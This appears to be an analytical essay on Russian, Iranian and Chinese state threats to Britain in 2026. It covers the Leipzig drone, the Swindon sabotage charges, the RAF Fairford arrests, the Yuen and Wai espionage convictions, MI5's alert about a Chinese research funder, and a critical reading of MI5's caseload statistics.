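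The German case came closer to killing people. On 4 August 2026 a drone carrying explosives turned up near a Ukrainian plane at Leipzig/Halle airport, and specialists defused the device. The plane was loaded with ammunition, according to Ynet's *Germany blames Russia for explosive drone attack, shuts Russian consulate in Bonn* (2026). Thomas (2026), in *Germany blames Moscow for Leipzig drone attack*, counts three drones, one of which reportedly hit the aircraft, an Antonov, without detonating. If that is right, the plane survived by luck, because of a faulty detonator or a bad connection. In July 2024 a parcel had caught fire at the airport's freight hub before it was loaded onto a plane, and another caught fire at a warehouse near Birmingham. Western officials blamed the GRU for both.

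Germany took four weeks to accuse Russia publicly. Alexander Dobrindt, the interior minister, said investigators recognised the drone's configuration, components, explosives and detonator from other Russian operations and from the war in Ukraine. Moulson (2026), in *Germany blames Russia for last month's attempted drone attack at Leipzig airport*, quotes him as saying that the device showed "a high degree of technical expertise", but that "low-level" agents seemed to have carried out the plan. He said intelligence also pointed to people acting for Russian state bodies, but didn't say which ones. He said the findings together "prove" Russian responsibility.

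The evidence Dobrindt made public is hard to call proof. Russian and Ukrainian drone designs have spread widely during four years of war, so familiar parts can't identify a sponsor on their own. They are more persuasive in combination with the other evidence. A private group with a grudge against Ukraine might copy a drone, but it would be less likely to have a sophisticated bomb, a target as specific as a loaded ammunition flight and hired hands to deliver it. The case against Russia probably rests mainly on the intelligence about people acting for Russian bodies, which outsiders can't check.

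Germany closed the Russian consulate in Bonn, effective 18 September, and said it would also close the Russian House, a cultural centre in Berlin. It promised to tighten entry controls for people from Russia, propose more EU sanctions, and increase pressure on the "shadow fleet", the tankers suspected of carrying Russian oil in breach of sanctions. Russian foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova called the accusation a "far-fetched and contrived pretext" for escalation and promised a response.

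Hours before the German announcement, someone damaged power infrastructure in Brandenburg, the state around Berlin, in what Ynet called suspected sabotage. Far-left groups have claimed arson attacks on Berlin's electricity supply in recent years, so without a suspect or a credible claim of responsibility, there is little evidence that Russia was involved. Meduza's *Britain’s domestic intelligence agency is devoting more resources to foreign threats* (2026) links to another unresolved case from September, a fire near Warsaw at a ground station for the Starlink satellite internet service, which the Polish security services suspected was Russian sabotage.

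### The Swindon charges

In early September, counter-terrorism officers arrested Joshua Cammidge, a 31-year-old from Swindon, where several companies make drones. Prosecutors charged him under the National Security Act 2023 with assisting a foreign intelligence service and preparing an act of sabotage. On 10 September he appeared before magistrates in London, who kept him in custody and sent the case to the Old Bailey for a hearing on 25 September.

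The prosecution said Cammidge had supplied details of four drone factories near his home and volunteered to sabotage them. He also allegedly carried out reconnaissance and researched a Wi-Fi jammer. His contact was a British man who had gone to Russia to fight against Ukraine, according to a Reuters report of the hearing in The Jerusalem Post, *UK man accused of Russian-linked plot against drone factories*. The prosecutor described the contact as a suspected representative of the GRU Volunteer Corps, which Russian military intelligence controls, according to ABC News' *British man charged with aiding Russian spies to sabotage UK drone factory* (2026).

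ABC News reports that he provided information between March and early September, while The Jerusalem Post says the conversations with the British fighter took place from 28 August to 3 September. Both reports can be correct if he was gathering or passing on information before those conversations began. In that case, the prosecution will have to show who received the information in the spring.

Cammidge entered no plea, but the prosecutor told the court that in his police interview he had strenuously denied the charges and said he never intended to sabotage anything. That defence is much stronger against the charge of preparing an act of sabotage, which requires an intention that the sabotage should happen. A jury that thought he was boasting or fantasising would have to acquit him of that charge. He could still be guilty of assisting a foreign intelligence service without wanting a factory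 to burn, because handing over useful information can be enough if he knew, or ought to have known, that it might help such a service.

The prosecution appears to have unusually direct evidence on that point. Cammidge allegedly told a former partner and a trusted colleague things that showed Russian intelligence was asking him to do this. "He knew exactly who he was communicating with," the prosecutor said. If the allegations are true, Cammidge knew more than Earl did about who he was working for. A jury might still wonder whether a Briton fighting in Russia spoke for the GRU or only wanted people to think he did.

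British drone factories had already drawn public threats from Russia. On 25 August, three days before the alleged week of messages began, a former senior Russian diplomat said that British factories making drones for Ukraine "could be attacked - not by Russia, but from unknown sources", according to CBS News' *Former senior Russian official warns "unknown sources" could attack U.K. factories*. That month, Russia also warned that it might strike British military targets if Ukraine kept using British-supplied long-range missiles. The former diplomat's remark is not evidence against the man in Swindon, but it does suggest that people close to the Russian government saw some advantage in making the British worry about deniable attacks. The Russian embassy in London did not comment on the charges.

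### Whether sabotage is a sign of weakness

McCallum argued that Russia was acting out of weakness. He described its progress in Ukraine as "minimal and horrifically costly". Euronews' *Russia remains 'aggressor number one,' UK's MI5 spy agency chief warns* (2026) links this to the increase in hybrid attacks across Europe. McCallum said that expelling 1,000 officials from Russian embassies since the invasion had reduced Russia's capabilities, and that its services were now "scrambling to pay criminals to do their bidding". He said these were "not the actions of a great power with the strategic upper hand".

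This is a reasonable description of Russia's position in the war, since an army that was winning quickly would have less reason to worry about one planeload of ammunition in Saxony. But it should reassure Britain only a little, because a country that can't overcome Ukraine's weapons at the front has more reason to attack them in airports and factories before they get there. Meduza also cites a Bloomberg report in which a Kremlin insider said Moscow would make Europe's life "hell" for supporting Ukraine. If that is the aim, Russia could succeed without the upper hand in the war, as long as enough European voters decide that helping Ukraine is more trouble than it's worth.

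The Leipzig case also does not fit well with the idea that Russia's spies have been reduced to hiring amateurs. If Dobrindt is right, amateurs handled only the last step, and someone skilled built the bomb. The expulsions may have removed Russia's best operatives from Europe without much affecting its engineers at home.

McCallum has practical reasons to stress Russian weakness. He wants potential recruits to think they would be working for a loser, and as early as 2020 he warned against exaggerating adversaries' strength. I put more weight on his account of how Russia now recruits, which court cases support, than on his assessment of its strategic position.

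### Iran after the outbreak of war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and American bombers used RAF Fairford for strikes on the country. The war gave Iran a new reason to strike at Britain and made military sites there a new kind of target. It can't explain everything that followed, because Iran had already plotted against people in Britain for years.

In October McCallum said operations connected to Iran had led to more than 50 arrests in the UK; h.ua dates the arrests to the previous year. Many of the operations targeted Jewish communities, according to Reuters. Iran was also using criminal proxies against its opponents, Iranian media organisations and Israeli interests. Persian-language broadcasters had been targets for some time, as the Dovtaev case showed, because they reach audiences inside Iran that the government can't easily control.

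The arrest figure needs care because some people who are arrested are never charged, and one plot can lead to many arrests. If the total includes the seven men held over Fairford, that incident accounts for up to about one arrest in seven. McCallum's figure a year earlier, more than 20 potentially lethal Iran-backed plots, was for plots, not arrests, so comparing the two can't show whether Iran became more active. Arrests are easier for outsiders to follow than plots, because they can lead to charges and trials.

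In one such case, prosecutors charged Vahid Aberi, a 39-year-old from Liverpool, with conduct intended to assist a foreign intelligence service, and he was facing trial in late August, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Man accused of assisting Iranian spies faces trial after undercover drone sting* (2026). An undercover operation can produce good evidence of what a suspect was willing to do, but it is weaker evidence that Iran asked him to do it if his contact was really working for someone else. In September police arrested two more people in a national security investigation linked to Iran.

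The attacks on Jewish sites were mostly arson and sabotage, and the British government says that Iranian proxies carried them out. In March 2026 arsonists set fire to four ambulances belonging to Hatzola, a Jewish volunteer ambulance service, in Golders Green, north London. A group calling itself the Islamic Movement of the Companions of the Right, which was almost unknown before that month, claimed the attack online. The government later said the group was linked to Iran, and a new name would suit a state that wanted to deny involvement. But anyone can claim an attack online. The link is more convincing where investigators can trace instructions or payments, and ministers have not published most of that evidence.

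McCallum also described a "major shift this year", the appearance of "Iranian ambitions to come at harder targets, like military sites". An air base is harder to attack than a dissident's house or a row of parked ambulances because it has fences, armed guards and, in wartime, considerable attention from MI5.

### RAF Fairford

In the early hours of 27 September 2026, police arrested five British men near RAF Fairford, a British base in Gloucestershire that the US Air Force runs, on suspicion of terrorism and explosives offences. Armed officers and army bomb-disposal teams went to the scene, and scores of residents had to leave their homes. Police later said they had found petrol in three vans at the site but no explosives, according to Associated Press' *MI5 chief says Iran is targeting military sites* (2026).

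The police later arrested two more men. All seven suspects were British and in their twenties, and by 12 October all were out on bail while the investigation continued. The police had neither charged nor cleared them yet, and could still call them back.

The United States withdrew its bombers from the base. Ynet's *UK PM Burnham says IRGC almost certainly behind RAF Fairford incident* (2026) puts the number at 12 B-1s, each able to carry more than 30 tonnes of bombs. The British government insisted that the base was still safe.

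On 30 September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said there were "strong indications" that Iran was involved in the incident near RAF Fairford (CNA, *UK PM says 'strong indications' Iran involved in airbase incident*, 2026), and that the authorities believed it had "played a part" (CBS News, *U.K. believes Iran "played a part" in incident near RAF Fairford base*). On 12 October he said it was "highly likely" that people in Iran had coordinated the suspected plot, and that the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps had almost certainly directed it (Holden, *UK PM Burnham says Iran's IRGC likely behind RAF Fairford incident*, 2026). The Revolutionary Guard is the branch of Iran's armed forces that protects the Islamic Republic itself, and it runs many of the country's operations abroad.

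Both phrases Burnham used on 12 October are terms from the probability yardstick, so he was probably repeating a formal assessment. "Almost certain" is the stronger of the two, so he seems to have been surer that the Revolutionary Guard directed the plot than that anyone coordinated it in Iran, which is slightly odd.

The two judgements can sensibly be read in two ways. Analysts could be nearly certain of the Guard's role but less certain where the organisers were, because the Guard has officers and allies outside Iran. Or the second judgement could depend on the first, meaning that if the plot came from Iran, the Guard almost certainly ran it. The overall chance that the Guard was responsible, working from Iran, would then be between 76 per cent (0.80 × 0.95, the bottom of each range) and 90 per cent. The accusation is confident on either reading, but the second leaves roughly a one-in-ten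 to one-in-four chance that it is wrong, which is more doubt than a jury should accept and more than most of the coverage conveyed.

The choice of target doesn't prove that a foreign state was behind the plot. In March 2003 peace activists broke into the same base and damaged fuel tankers and bomb trailers to delay the American bombing of Iraq, and no foreign state had directed them. Young British men angry about the bombing of Iran could have had a similar idea. The government must be relying on other evidence, presumably messages, payments or intelligence from inside Iran, but it had published none of it by the time of McCallum's speech.

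Prosecutors might not need to publish it either. They could charge conspiracy to commit arson without proving who was behind the plot, just as the aggravated arson charges in the Leyton trial required no proof of a link to Russia. A sabotage charge under the National Security Act would require them to meet the foreign power condition, though showing an intention to benefit a foreign power would be enough.

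Iran denied involvement. It had previously said that it considered any base used to attack its territory a legitimate target, which would include places like Fairford. That position is consistent with the denial but makes it less reassuring. Ed Miliband, the Foreign Secretary, announced on 12 October that the government had summoned the Iranian ambassador, according to Radio Farda's *نخست‌وزیر بریتانیا*.

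McCallum said the next day that Fairford was "not unique" and that there had been other examples in the UK and around the world. Police also made arrests connected with RAF Molesworth, a Cambridgeshire base where the American military analyses intelligence. The American presence at the two bases is not enough to show that Iran was involved in either case.

According to h.ua, McCallum also said that the limited skills of Iran's agents and proxies restricted what it could do in Britain. The Fairford case partly supports this. The men, if they were attackers, had petrol rather than explosives, and police reached them before they lit it. But the United States moved a dozen heavy bombers away from the base, which it had been using to bomb Iran. If the Guard did direct the plot, it achieved a military result for the price of some vans and fuel, even though the attack failed. That weakens any argument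 that clumsy proxies mean the threat is under control.

### Britain's measures against the Revolutionary Guard

Successive British governments had resisted demands to ban the Revolutionary Guard as a terrorist organisation. The Terrorism Act 2000 lets ministers ban terrorist groups but did not extend to state-backed bodies, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Britain proscribes IRGC, HAYI as terror group after attacks on Jewish community*. Ministers therefore rushed the National Security (State Threats) Act 2026 through Parliament. The Act creates a parallel list for organisations that threaten national security on behalf of states and, despite the newspaper's headline, does not label them terrorist groups.

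On 13 July the government named the Revolutionary Guard, the Islamic Movement of the Companions of the Right and the GRU Volunteer Corps, which later featured in the Swindon case, as the first three groups it would designate as state threats. Xinhua's *Britain moves to designate IRGC, two other groups as state threats* (2026) noted that Parliament still had to approve the designations. By September, ABC News was describing support for the Volunteer Corps as banned.

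Designation makes it a crime to support or assist one of these organisations in activities linked to Britain, or to knowingly take a material benefit from one. Some of these offences carry a maximum sentence of life. The Home Office's *Support for IRGC outlawed in crackdown on foreign state proxies* (2026) presented the measure as a way to deal with foreign state-backed activity in the UK.

Much of this conduct was already illegal. Someone who took money from Iranian intelligence to watch a synagogue could go to prison for up to 14 years under the 2023 Act. The new law probably helps prosecutors most in cases involving groups like the Companions of the Right. Under the older offence, they would have had to persuade a jury that an online name was a front for an intelligence service. Now they can rely on the government's list and concentrate on what the defendant did for the group. The drawback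 is that the government decides that question for every case before any trial begins, partly on secret evidence.

Iran's foreign ministry called the designation unjustified and irresponsible. It argued that the Guard is an official part of the country's armed forces and that targeting a state institution breaks international law, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran accuses UK of violating international law over IRGC terror designation*. The Guard is officially part of Iran's armed forces, which is why Britain had needed a new kind of list.

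Britain can prosecute a recruit on its own soil much more easily than an officer in Tehran. After Fairford, Burnham also promised new sanctions on Iran. But Britain had already sanctioned the entire Revolutionary Guard, so any new sanctions would have to target other Iranian bodies, or individuals and companies that help the Guard and were not yet sanctioned.

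## China in 2026: espionage convictions and a warning to universities

In a 2022 joint address with the director of the FBI, which MI5 published, McCallum called the problem of China a "strategic contest across decades". Chinese agencies mostly want research, commercial secrets and influence over decision-makers, and sabotage has little part in his case against them. They can also wait for results. Cultivating contacts in a university laboratory may take years, while an arsonist hired by Russia needs one night. The laboratory may never notice a theft, because copying a file leaves the original in place. Counts of arrests and incidents therefore probably understate Chinese activity more than Russian or Iranian activity.

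Britain also has more to lose by confronting China than by confronting Russia or Iran. Its trade with China is worth roughly £100 billion a year, while it trades very little with the other two. Expelling Russian spies cost British business almost nothing, but a similar campaign against China could put exports, investment and university income at risk. Associated Press' *UK’s MI5 chief calls China a security threat* (2025) reported that McCallum placed China among the "big three" state threats, alongside the "more reckless" Russia and Iran.

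The contrast is useful but oversimplified. The people McCallum described as the first convicted in Britain of national security offences connected to Beijing had been watching exiles, much as Iran's proxies do, rather than stealing technology.

### The conviction of Bill Yuen and Peter Wai

Chung Biu "Bill" Yuen, 66, was a retired Hong Kong police superintendent. Mok (2026) reports in *UK court jails 2 Hongkongers tied to trade office* that he was a manager at the Hong Kong Economic and Trade Office in London, which represents the territory's government. Chi Leung "Peter" Wai, 41, was a former Metropolitan Police officer who had joined the Border Force at Heathrow and also ran a security firm. Both held British and Chinese nationality.

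Yuen was Wai's handler, according to Newswav's *Two men jailed in UK for spying for China*. Prosecutors said the pair posed as police or intelligence officers to watch Hong Kong dissidents, whom they called "cockroaches". Associated Press' *A UK border official and a former Hong Kong cop sentenced* (2026) names Nathan Law, a former Hong Kong legislator, among the targets. In 2023, Hong Kong police offered HK$1 million for information leading to Law's arrest. The men also gathered information on British politicians critical of China, including Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative Party leader.

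Wai used his government job to search a Home Office computer system for people who interested the Hong Kong authorities. Hong Kong Watch's *UK signals zero tolerance for foreign espionage*, a statement from a London campaign group, identifies the system as the immigration database and says he used it to track activists and their families. Such records can contain addresses and relatives' names, which would take a long time to find through physical surveillance.

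The operation ended in Pontefract, West Yorkshire. A former employer in Hong Kong had accused a woman living there of a £16 million fraud. A group tried and failed to abduct her from her flat while the security services monitored them, according to Newswav's *Spies jailed over ‘shadow police’ operations for China in UK*. Counter Terror Business' *Two men jailed after spying for Hong Kong and China* reports that the resulting arrests disrupted Yuen and Wai. Unlike the rest of the case, an employer's fraud complaint is not an obvious job for an intelligence service. The same people may have been doing both political and private work.

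On 7 May 2026, after a two-month trial at the Old Bailey, a jury convicted both men of assisting a foreign intelligence service. It also convicted Wai of misconduct in public office for his use of the Home Office system. On 18 June the judge sentenced Wai to a total of ten years in prison and Yuen to eight. Cheema Grubb (2026), in *R v Yuen and Wai Sentencing Remarks*, noted that no offence-specific sentencing guidelines applied, so she had to reason from general principles and comparable cases. Judges in later cases will probably look at her decision.

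According to her remarks, the first count covered the period from 20 December 2023, the day the new offences came into force, to 2 May 2024. The prosecution could therefore use the 2023 Act and did not have to show that China was an "enemy", the difficulty that had ended the case against Cash and Berry the previous autumn. The convictions were under section 3(2) of the Act, which doesn't require an intention to help a foreign service.

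It is less clear how far up the chain of command the verdict reaches. AsiaOne's *2 men jailed in Britain for spying for China* (2026), a Reuters report, says the men spied "on behalf of Hong Kong, and ultimately China". Hong Kong's government answers to Beijing, so "ultimately China" is a fair description of where authority lies. But the jury probably didn't have to decide whether anyone in Beijing had ordered the surveillance or knew about it.

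The Chinese embassy called the case "slander and suppression against Chinese citizens" (Li, 2026, *Chinese embassy in UK denounces jailing of 2 Hongkongers for spying*). This is the least persuasive of the Chinese denials in 2026, because the defendants were also British citizens and twelve jurors convicted them after hearing two months of evidence that their lawyers could challenge.

### The alert of 30 September

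Thirteen days before McCallum's speech, MI5 published an "Espionage Alert" about the China General Technology Research Institute (CGTRI). MI5 said the institute had "very strong ties" to the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's civilian intelligence service, and that its main purpose was to fund academic research that "directly improves MSS technical capability for espionage". AsiaOne's *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* (2026) reports that this was the first such alert MI5 had published independently. An earlier alert, sent to Parliament in November 2025, warned of Chinese spies posing as headhunters, according to AFP's *MI5 issues Chinese spying 'alert' to UK MPs* (2025).

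The institute belongs to a state-owned conglomerate, and its name sometimes appears in English as the China Academy of General Technology. It funded projects on artificial intelligence, cybersecurity, covert communications and steganography (hiding information inside something that looks ordinary).

Steganography, the hiding of messages inside ordinary files, is one kind of university research that a spy agency might pay for. A digital photograph stores the red, green and blue in each pixel as numbers from 0 to 255. Nobody can see the difference between a 200 and a 201, so a sender can use the last binary digit of each number to carry part of a message. A 12-megapixel picture has 36 million of these numbers, enough to hide about 4.5 megabytes if nobody compresses the file afterwards. An agent could report to a handler by posting holiday pictures. Academics study the same methods for harmless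 reasons, such as marking images to show who owns them, and also study how to detect hidden data. The MSS would be interested in both kinds of work.

MI5 counted more than 100 UK-based academics who had contributed to projects that the institute funded. China Money Network's *MI5 Issues Spy Alert to UK Universities Over Chinese Front Company* (2026), which summarises a report in the *Guardian*, says that the institute gave money to 100 or more academics. That is a stronger claim, because someone who wrote a paper with a colleague in China could have contributed to a funded project without receiving any of the money. Times Higher Education's *MI5 issues China espionage warning to UK universities* (2026) says the academics contributed "unknowingly", but MI5 wrote only that many had acted in good faith, so some may not have.

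According to the *Guardian* summary, MI5 believes it has clear evidence that sensitive information reached Chinese intelligence. MI5 did not publish that evidence with the accusation. Outsiders can check that the institute exists and which papers credit it with funding, but they cannot verify its relationship with the MSS.

### From first contact to disclosure

Public accounts of the alert suggest how a typical case could run, though they don't follow any single academic. A researcher at a Chinese university invites a computer scientist in Britain to collaborate on hiding data in images. The Chinese researcher may be genuine. The money comes from a grant held by the Chinese university, and the British partner may never ask who awarded it. *'Imaginary and purely fabricated'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in some cases academics may not have known the institute was paying for the project.

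The two then work as academics normally do, exchanging drafts, code and test results. Funders expect progress reports, so the institute can receive unpublished findings without stealing them and pass them to the MSS. Some British-based academics also received Chinese awards, according to the *Guardian* summary. An award costs little and makes it more awkward for the recipient to turn down the next proposal.

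The MSS can read much of this research for free once it is published in journals, but a funder chooses the question and sees the failed attempts, which papers tend to leave out. A funder also learns which foreign experts are good and which are easy to deal with.

Chinese intelligence also recruits people through fake job offers. In the 2022 joint address, McCallum described a British aviation expert who received an attractive offer online and travelled to China twice, where his hosts wined and dined him. A Chinese company run by intelligence officers then paid him for detailed technical information on military aircraft. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that Chinese spies were aggressively using job platforms to find people with access to sensitive information.

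The aviation expert could have realised that something was wrong when a supposed employer asked about military aircraft. A researcher on a funded project may never get such a warning, because nobody asks for a secret and each request looks like ordinary scientific cooperation. Training academics to spot suspicious behaviour would do little good in such cases, which is presumably why MI5 named the funder.

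### What universities have to do

MI5 told universities to immediately review any current or planned work with the institute. It also told academics to make sure that the institute isn't the ultimate source of money for their projects with Chinese universities, and said anyone who wants to continue should get their own legal advice. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, went further and wrote to the heads of all UK universities to make sure they helped staff "end all arrangements" with the institute.

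The alert points to two offences in the 2023 Act, assisting a foreign intelligence service and obtaining a material benefit from one. Yuen and Wai committed the first. Wonkhe's *Espionage alert sees MI5 take an interest in Chinese research collaboration* (2026) explains that publishing the alert changes what an academic "ought reasonably to know". A researcher who could plausibly say on 29 September that the institute looked like any other Chinese funder would have a much weaker excuse after the alert.

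Prosecuting an academic would still be harder than MI5 suggests in its warning. Chinese spies could use a better method of hiding data in pictures either in the UK or abroad, and if they used it abroad, prosecutors would also have to show harm to British interests. MI5 wrote that the research supports espionage that "poses a threat to UK national security", but a prosecutor would have to prove that connection to a jury. An academic whose Chinese partner had concealed the funder would have a reasonable defence. I expect the threat of prosecution to end far more projects than actual prosecutions do.

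Universities that want to comply may find it difficult. Wonkhe, a higher education news site, points out that Britain has no national database of international research collaborations and that an overseas partner's ultimate funder is very hard to trace. Parliament has passed a measure that would let the English university regulator monitor some foreign funding, but it is not in force, and its purpose is to protect free speech rather than to catch spies. The warning also covers only one named institute. If MI5 is right about the MSS, the ministry can move its grants to a body with a different name.

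### Trade, security and who decides

Through 2026 the government sought both to trade with China and to stop it from spying. Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, visited China in January. The government also approved plans for China's largest embassy in Europe, near the Tower of London, despite critics' warnings that the site would make spying and sabotage easier. After the September alert, Jarvis said that international partnerships were "vital" for British universities to thrive, and promised "robust action" against threats. Chris McDonald, the science minister, offered universities advice and support.

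The argument for this approach is that most contact with China is harmless and much of it is valuable. China is a major scientific power, so a British laboratory that refused to work with anyone there might avoid an occasional spy but would also lose good colleagues. Universities also rely heavily on fees from overseas students. On this view, the sensible policy is to find and cut only the dangerous connections.

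Critics doubt that the government finds them soon enough. *There is no place for Chinese espionage in British universities* (2026), a *Spectator* opinion piece, calls the alert "hardly news" and asks why the country's best institutions were so naïve and so slow to confront Beijing. The complaint about speed has some force, since more than 100 academics had worked on the institute's projects before MI5 spoke publicly. Wonkhe, which is far less hostile to universities, also infers that the usual private conversations with their leaders had not worked well enough.

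The *Spectator* piece is weaker when it moves from one funder to Chinese students in general. It says that the Chinese Communist Party set up a student association in the West in the late 1970s partly to gather information on what its students were doing. If so, the students were among the people being watched. In the Yuen and Wai case, too, many of the targets had come from Hong Kong. Treating everyone with ties to China as a suspect would discourage the people best placed to report this kind of pressure from coming forward. Hong Kong Watch also wants a firm response, but one aimed at the perpetrators, and it welcomed the prison sentences.

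Formally, MI5 has stayed out of the argument over trade. In 2022 McCallum said the aim was not to cut Britain off from China, and since 2024 he has said that the big choices belong to ministers. The September alert is consistent with this, because it names a single institute and doesn't tell universities to stop working with Chinese partners. But publishing it still affected ministers' choices, because they could hardly have encouraged closer research ties that week without explaining how universities would check the funding. McDonogh (2026), in *MI5 issues rare security alert accusing China of espionage*, treated the alert as a political event as well as a security notice.

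China rejects all of it. Its London embassy called the June warning about job platforms "entirely fabricated" and "malicious slander". It described the September allegations as "imaginary and purely fabricated", made a formal protest, and urged British intelligence to stop "undermining educational exchanges and research co-operation". The embassy would be expected to issue a blanket denial whether or not the accusation was true, so the denial is little evidence about the institute. The complaint about research has more substance. University lawyers who can't trace a Chinese partner's funding may advise against a project, and some of the projects dropped for this reason will have had nothing to do with the MSS.

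## October 2026: the claim of a new era and the figures behind it

Two weeks after the alert about Chinese research funding, McCallum discussed China, Russia and Iran together in an argument about how Britain's security had changed. CNN quotes him as saying that MI5's operations against terrorism and against hostile states were now "pretty much of equal scale", which he called "a huge shift". CNN also quotes him as saying that MI5 was devoting more resource to state threats than it had during the Cold War, that its state threats caseload had quadrupled in ten years, and that the heightened threat was not a "temporary blip". He concluded that Britain had entered a new era that required "a new response", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats* (2026).

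Most of this describes MI5 itself, and there is little reason to doubt it. MI5 knows how many cases it has open, and the Intelligence and Security Committee, which sees classified material, could catch an invented number. But the conclusion is about threats, and a rise in workload shows a rise in threats only if MI5 was looking for them about as hard at the start of the period as at the end.

### State threats and terrorism

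The two missions had become equal in scale before 2026. GB News' *Britain needs to 'defend itself robustly' against Chinese security threats* reported that McCallum said in 2025 that MI5 faced "a second menace of equal or even greater scale" in state threats, so his 2026 wording is slightly milder. He may not have meant the same thing both times, since a "menace" is a threat MI5 faces, while an "operational mission" is work MI5 does.

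State threats must have drawn level with counter-terrorism mainly by growing. MI5 had cut its counter-terrorism work slightly by 2024, but terrorism itself doesn't seem to have declined. The official threat level rose to "severe" in April 2026 for the first time in five years, according to The News International's *MI5 intelligence chief Ken McCallum issues stark warning over threats facing UK* (2026). "Severe" officially means that an attack is highly likely, which is probably why McCallum used those words in October. Anadolu Agency's *UK faces rising threat from far-right terrorism, warns MI5 chief* quotes him as saying that anti-immigration and anti-Muslim grievances were "tipping into terrorist intent" in a growing number of cases.

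The Committee's old figures show that hostile states took up 14.5% of MI5's effort in 2013/14 and 13% in 2018/19, so 14% is a fair guess for 2016. If "equal scale" means about half of the effort today, the share is about 3.6 times as large as it was then, while the caseload is four times as large. If MI5 as a whole also grew by about a tenth, its total effort on hostile states would have grown about as much as the caseload. These figures are consistent with hostile states becoming more active and MI5 moving people across to keep up, but also with MI5 moving people first and those people finding activity that had been going on all along.

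### What quadrupled

McCallum said "our state threats caseload has quadrupled", but several news outlets reported that the threats themselves had quadrupled. Khanna (2026), in *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head*, wrote of a fourfold increase in threats from hostile states, primarily Russia, Iran and China. Anadolu Agency reported McCallum as warning that threats from foreign adversaries had quadrupled. The News International also gave the supposed fourfold rise in threats as the reason MI5's two missions had become comparable.

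Crime statistics show why the distinction matters. In the 2010s, police forces in England and Wales got better at recording violence, and the number of violent offences they recorded rose steeply. The national crime survey, which asks a sample of people whether anyone has attacked them, showed no such rise. Espionage has only the equivalent of the police records, because victims of a competent spy don't know they are victims and so couldn't report it in a survey.

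CNN does not break down the fourfold rise by country, and the cases linked to each country may have grown at very different rates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that MI5 had 100 state threat cases in 2016, of which 50 were Chinese, 40 Russian and 10 Iranian. The total would reach 400 if Chinese cases doubled to 100, Russian cases quadrupled to 160 and Iranian cases rose fourteenfold to 140.

The press was also imprecise about the number of Russian officials that governments have expelled since the invasion of Ukraine. CNN reports more than 1,000, but Anadolu Agency quotes McCallum as saying "almost 1,000".

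### From fourfold to a yearly rate

Something that quadruples in ten years grows by about 15% a year on average (4^(1/10) ≈ 1.149). At that rate, it doubles every five years. McCallum presumably rounded. If the true multiple is between 3.5 and 4.5, the yearly rate is between 13% and 16%.

The figures in his earlier speeches suggest that the growth was far from steady. MI5's state threat investigations rose by 48% in the year to October 2024, and the number of people under investigation rose by 35% in the following year. If both figures had measured the caseload, it would have doubled in those two years (1.48 × 1.35 = 2.0). It would then have doubled only once more over the other eight years of the decade, growing by about 9% a year.

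The latest of those eight years included the war with Iran and the Fairford arrests. If the caseload grew by, say, 20% that year, then growth from 2016 to 2023 averaged less than 8% a year. That would be surprisingly slow for a period that included the Salisbury poisoning and the first year and a half of full-scale war in Ukraine. It would also mean that something changed sharply around the end of 2023. There are at least two possible explanations. The new espionage law came into force that December, and Russian recruitment through messaging apps was becoming common at about the same time, but only the recruitment is a change in the threat.

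But this calculation equates investigations with individuals. If MI5 had 20 investigations into two people each and opened ten more into one person each, investigations would rise by 50% but individuals by only 25%, from 40 to 50. The 48% rise in investigations would overstate the rise in people if MI5's cases shifted towards lone volunteers, and understate it if they shifted towards larger groups.

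Paton Walsh (2025), in *'A new era'*, describes the 35% as a rise in the number of suspects "investigated annually". A yearly count includes people whose cases open and close during the year, most of whom a single-day count would miss. If MI5 cleared suspects faster, the yearly count could rise while the number under investigation on any given day fell. McCallum's "caseload" could be either kind of count, or a measure that gives more weight to complicated cases. The growth probably sped up after 2023, because two large rises in a row are hard to explain otherwise, but the exact doubling may be a coincidence.

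### How a caseload can quadruple

The number of open cases equals the number of new cases each year multiplied by the average number of years a case stays open, a relationship known as Little's law. The number of new cases depends on how many hostile operations there are and what share of them MI5 detects. All the numbers in the table are invented, and every row for 2026 has four times the caseload of 2016.

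| | Hostile operations a year | Share MI5 detects | Years a case stays open | Open cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 1,000 | 10% | 1 | 100 |
| 2026: more hostile activity | 4,000 | 10% | 1 | 400 |
| 2026: better detection | 1,000 | 40% | 1 | 400 |
| 2026: longer cases | 1,000 | 10% | 4 | 400 |
| 2026: some of each | 1,600 | 12.5% | 2 | 400 |
| 2026: more activity, worse detection | 8,000 | 5% | 1 | 400 |

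If detection improves and hostile activity stays the same, the caseload quadruples. In the last row, by contrast, hostile activity grows eightfold and MI5's figures show only half of that. So the caseload's weakness as a measure is not in itself a reason to think that McCallum exaggerated.

The most obvious reason for better detection is that more people are looking. Some of the staff MI5 moved to state threats after Salisbury stayed there, and the share of its effort that goes to hostile states has risen about 3.6-fold since 2016, if the estimate above is right. Staff numbers also limit how many cases MI5 can open, so when it has more leads than its investigators can pursue, the caseload partly depends on how many investigators it has. In 2024 McCallum spoke of things that "we just can't get to".

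Tips have probably increased as well. MI5 has spent years warning officials, academics and MPs about fake recruiters on networking sites, and people who have heard the warning are more likely to report a strange approach. Friendly services expelled hundreds of Russian officers and must have learned much about their contacts. The move from trained officers to hired criminals may also help detection, because amateurs leave messages on their phones and film their own arson. But it hinders detection when police mistake a hired arsonist for an ordinary one.

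New offences should have a limited effect on how many cases MI5 opens, because MI5 could investigate spies before 2023 without waiting for a crime. They may have a larger effect on how long cases last. MI5's work on an embassy spy could end when the spy was expelled. A prosecution takes much longer. Police arrested Yuen and Wai in May 2024, and a judge sentenced them in June 2026. If MI5 counts a case as open until the trial ends, prosecuting people instead of expelling them would raise the caseload even if the number of new cases stayed flat.

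The size of McCallum's multiple also depends heavily on its starting year. In 2016 MI5 was still rebuilding its work on hostile states after the cuts of the 2000s, and growth from a low base looks larger. Using the share of effort as a crude stand-in for the caseload, the rise to today is about 2.5 times from the late 1990s, but nearly seventeenfold from 2008/09, when the share was 3%. McCallum's multiple falls between these two, and ten years is a natural period to choose.

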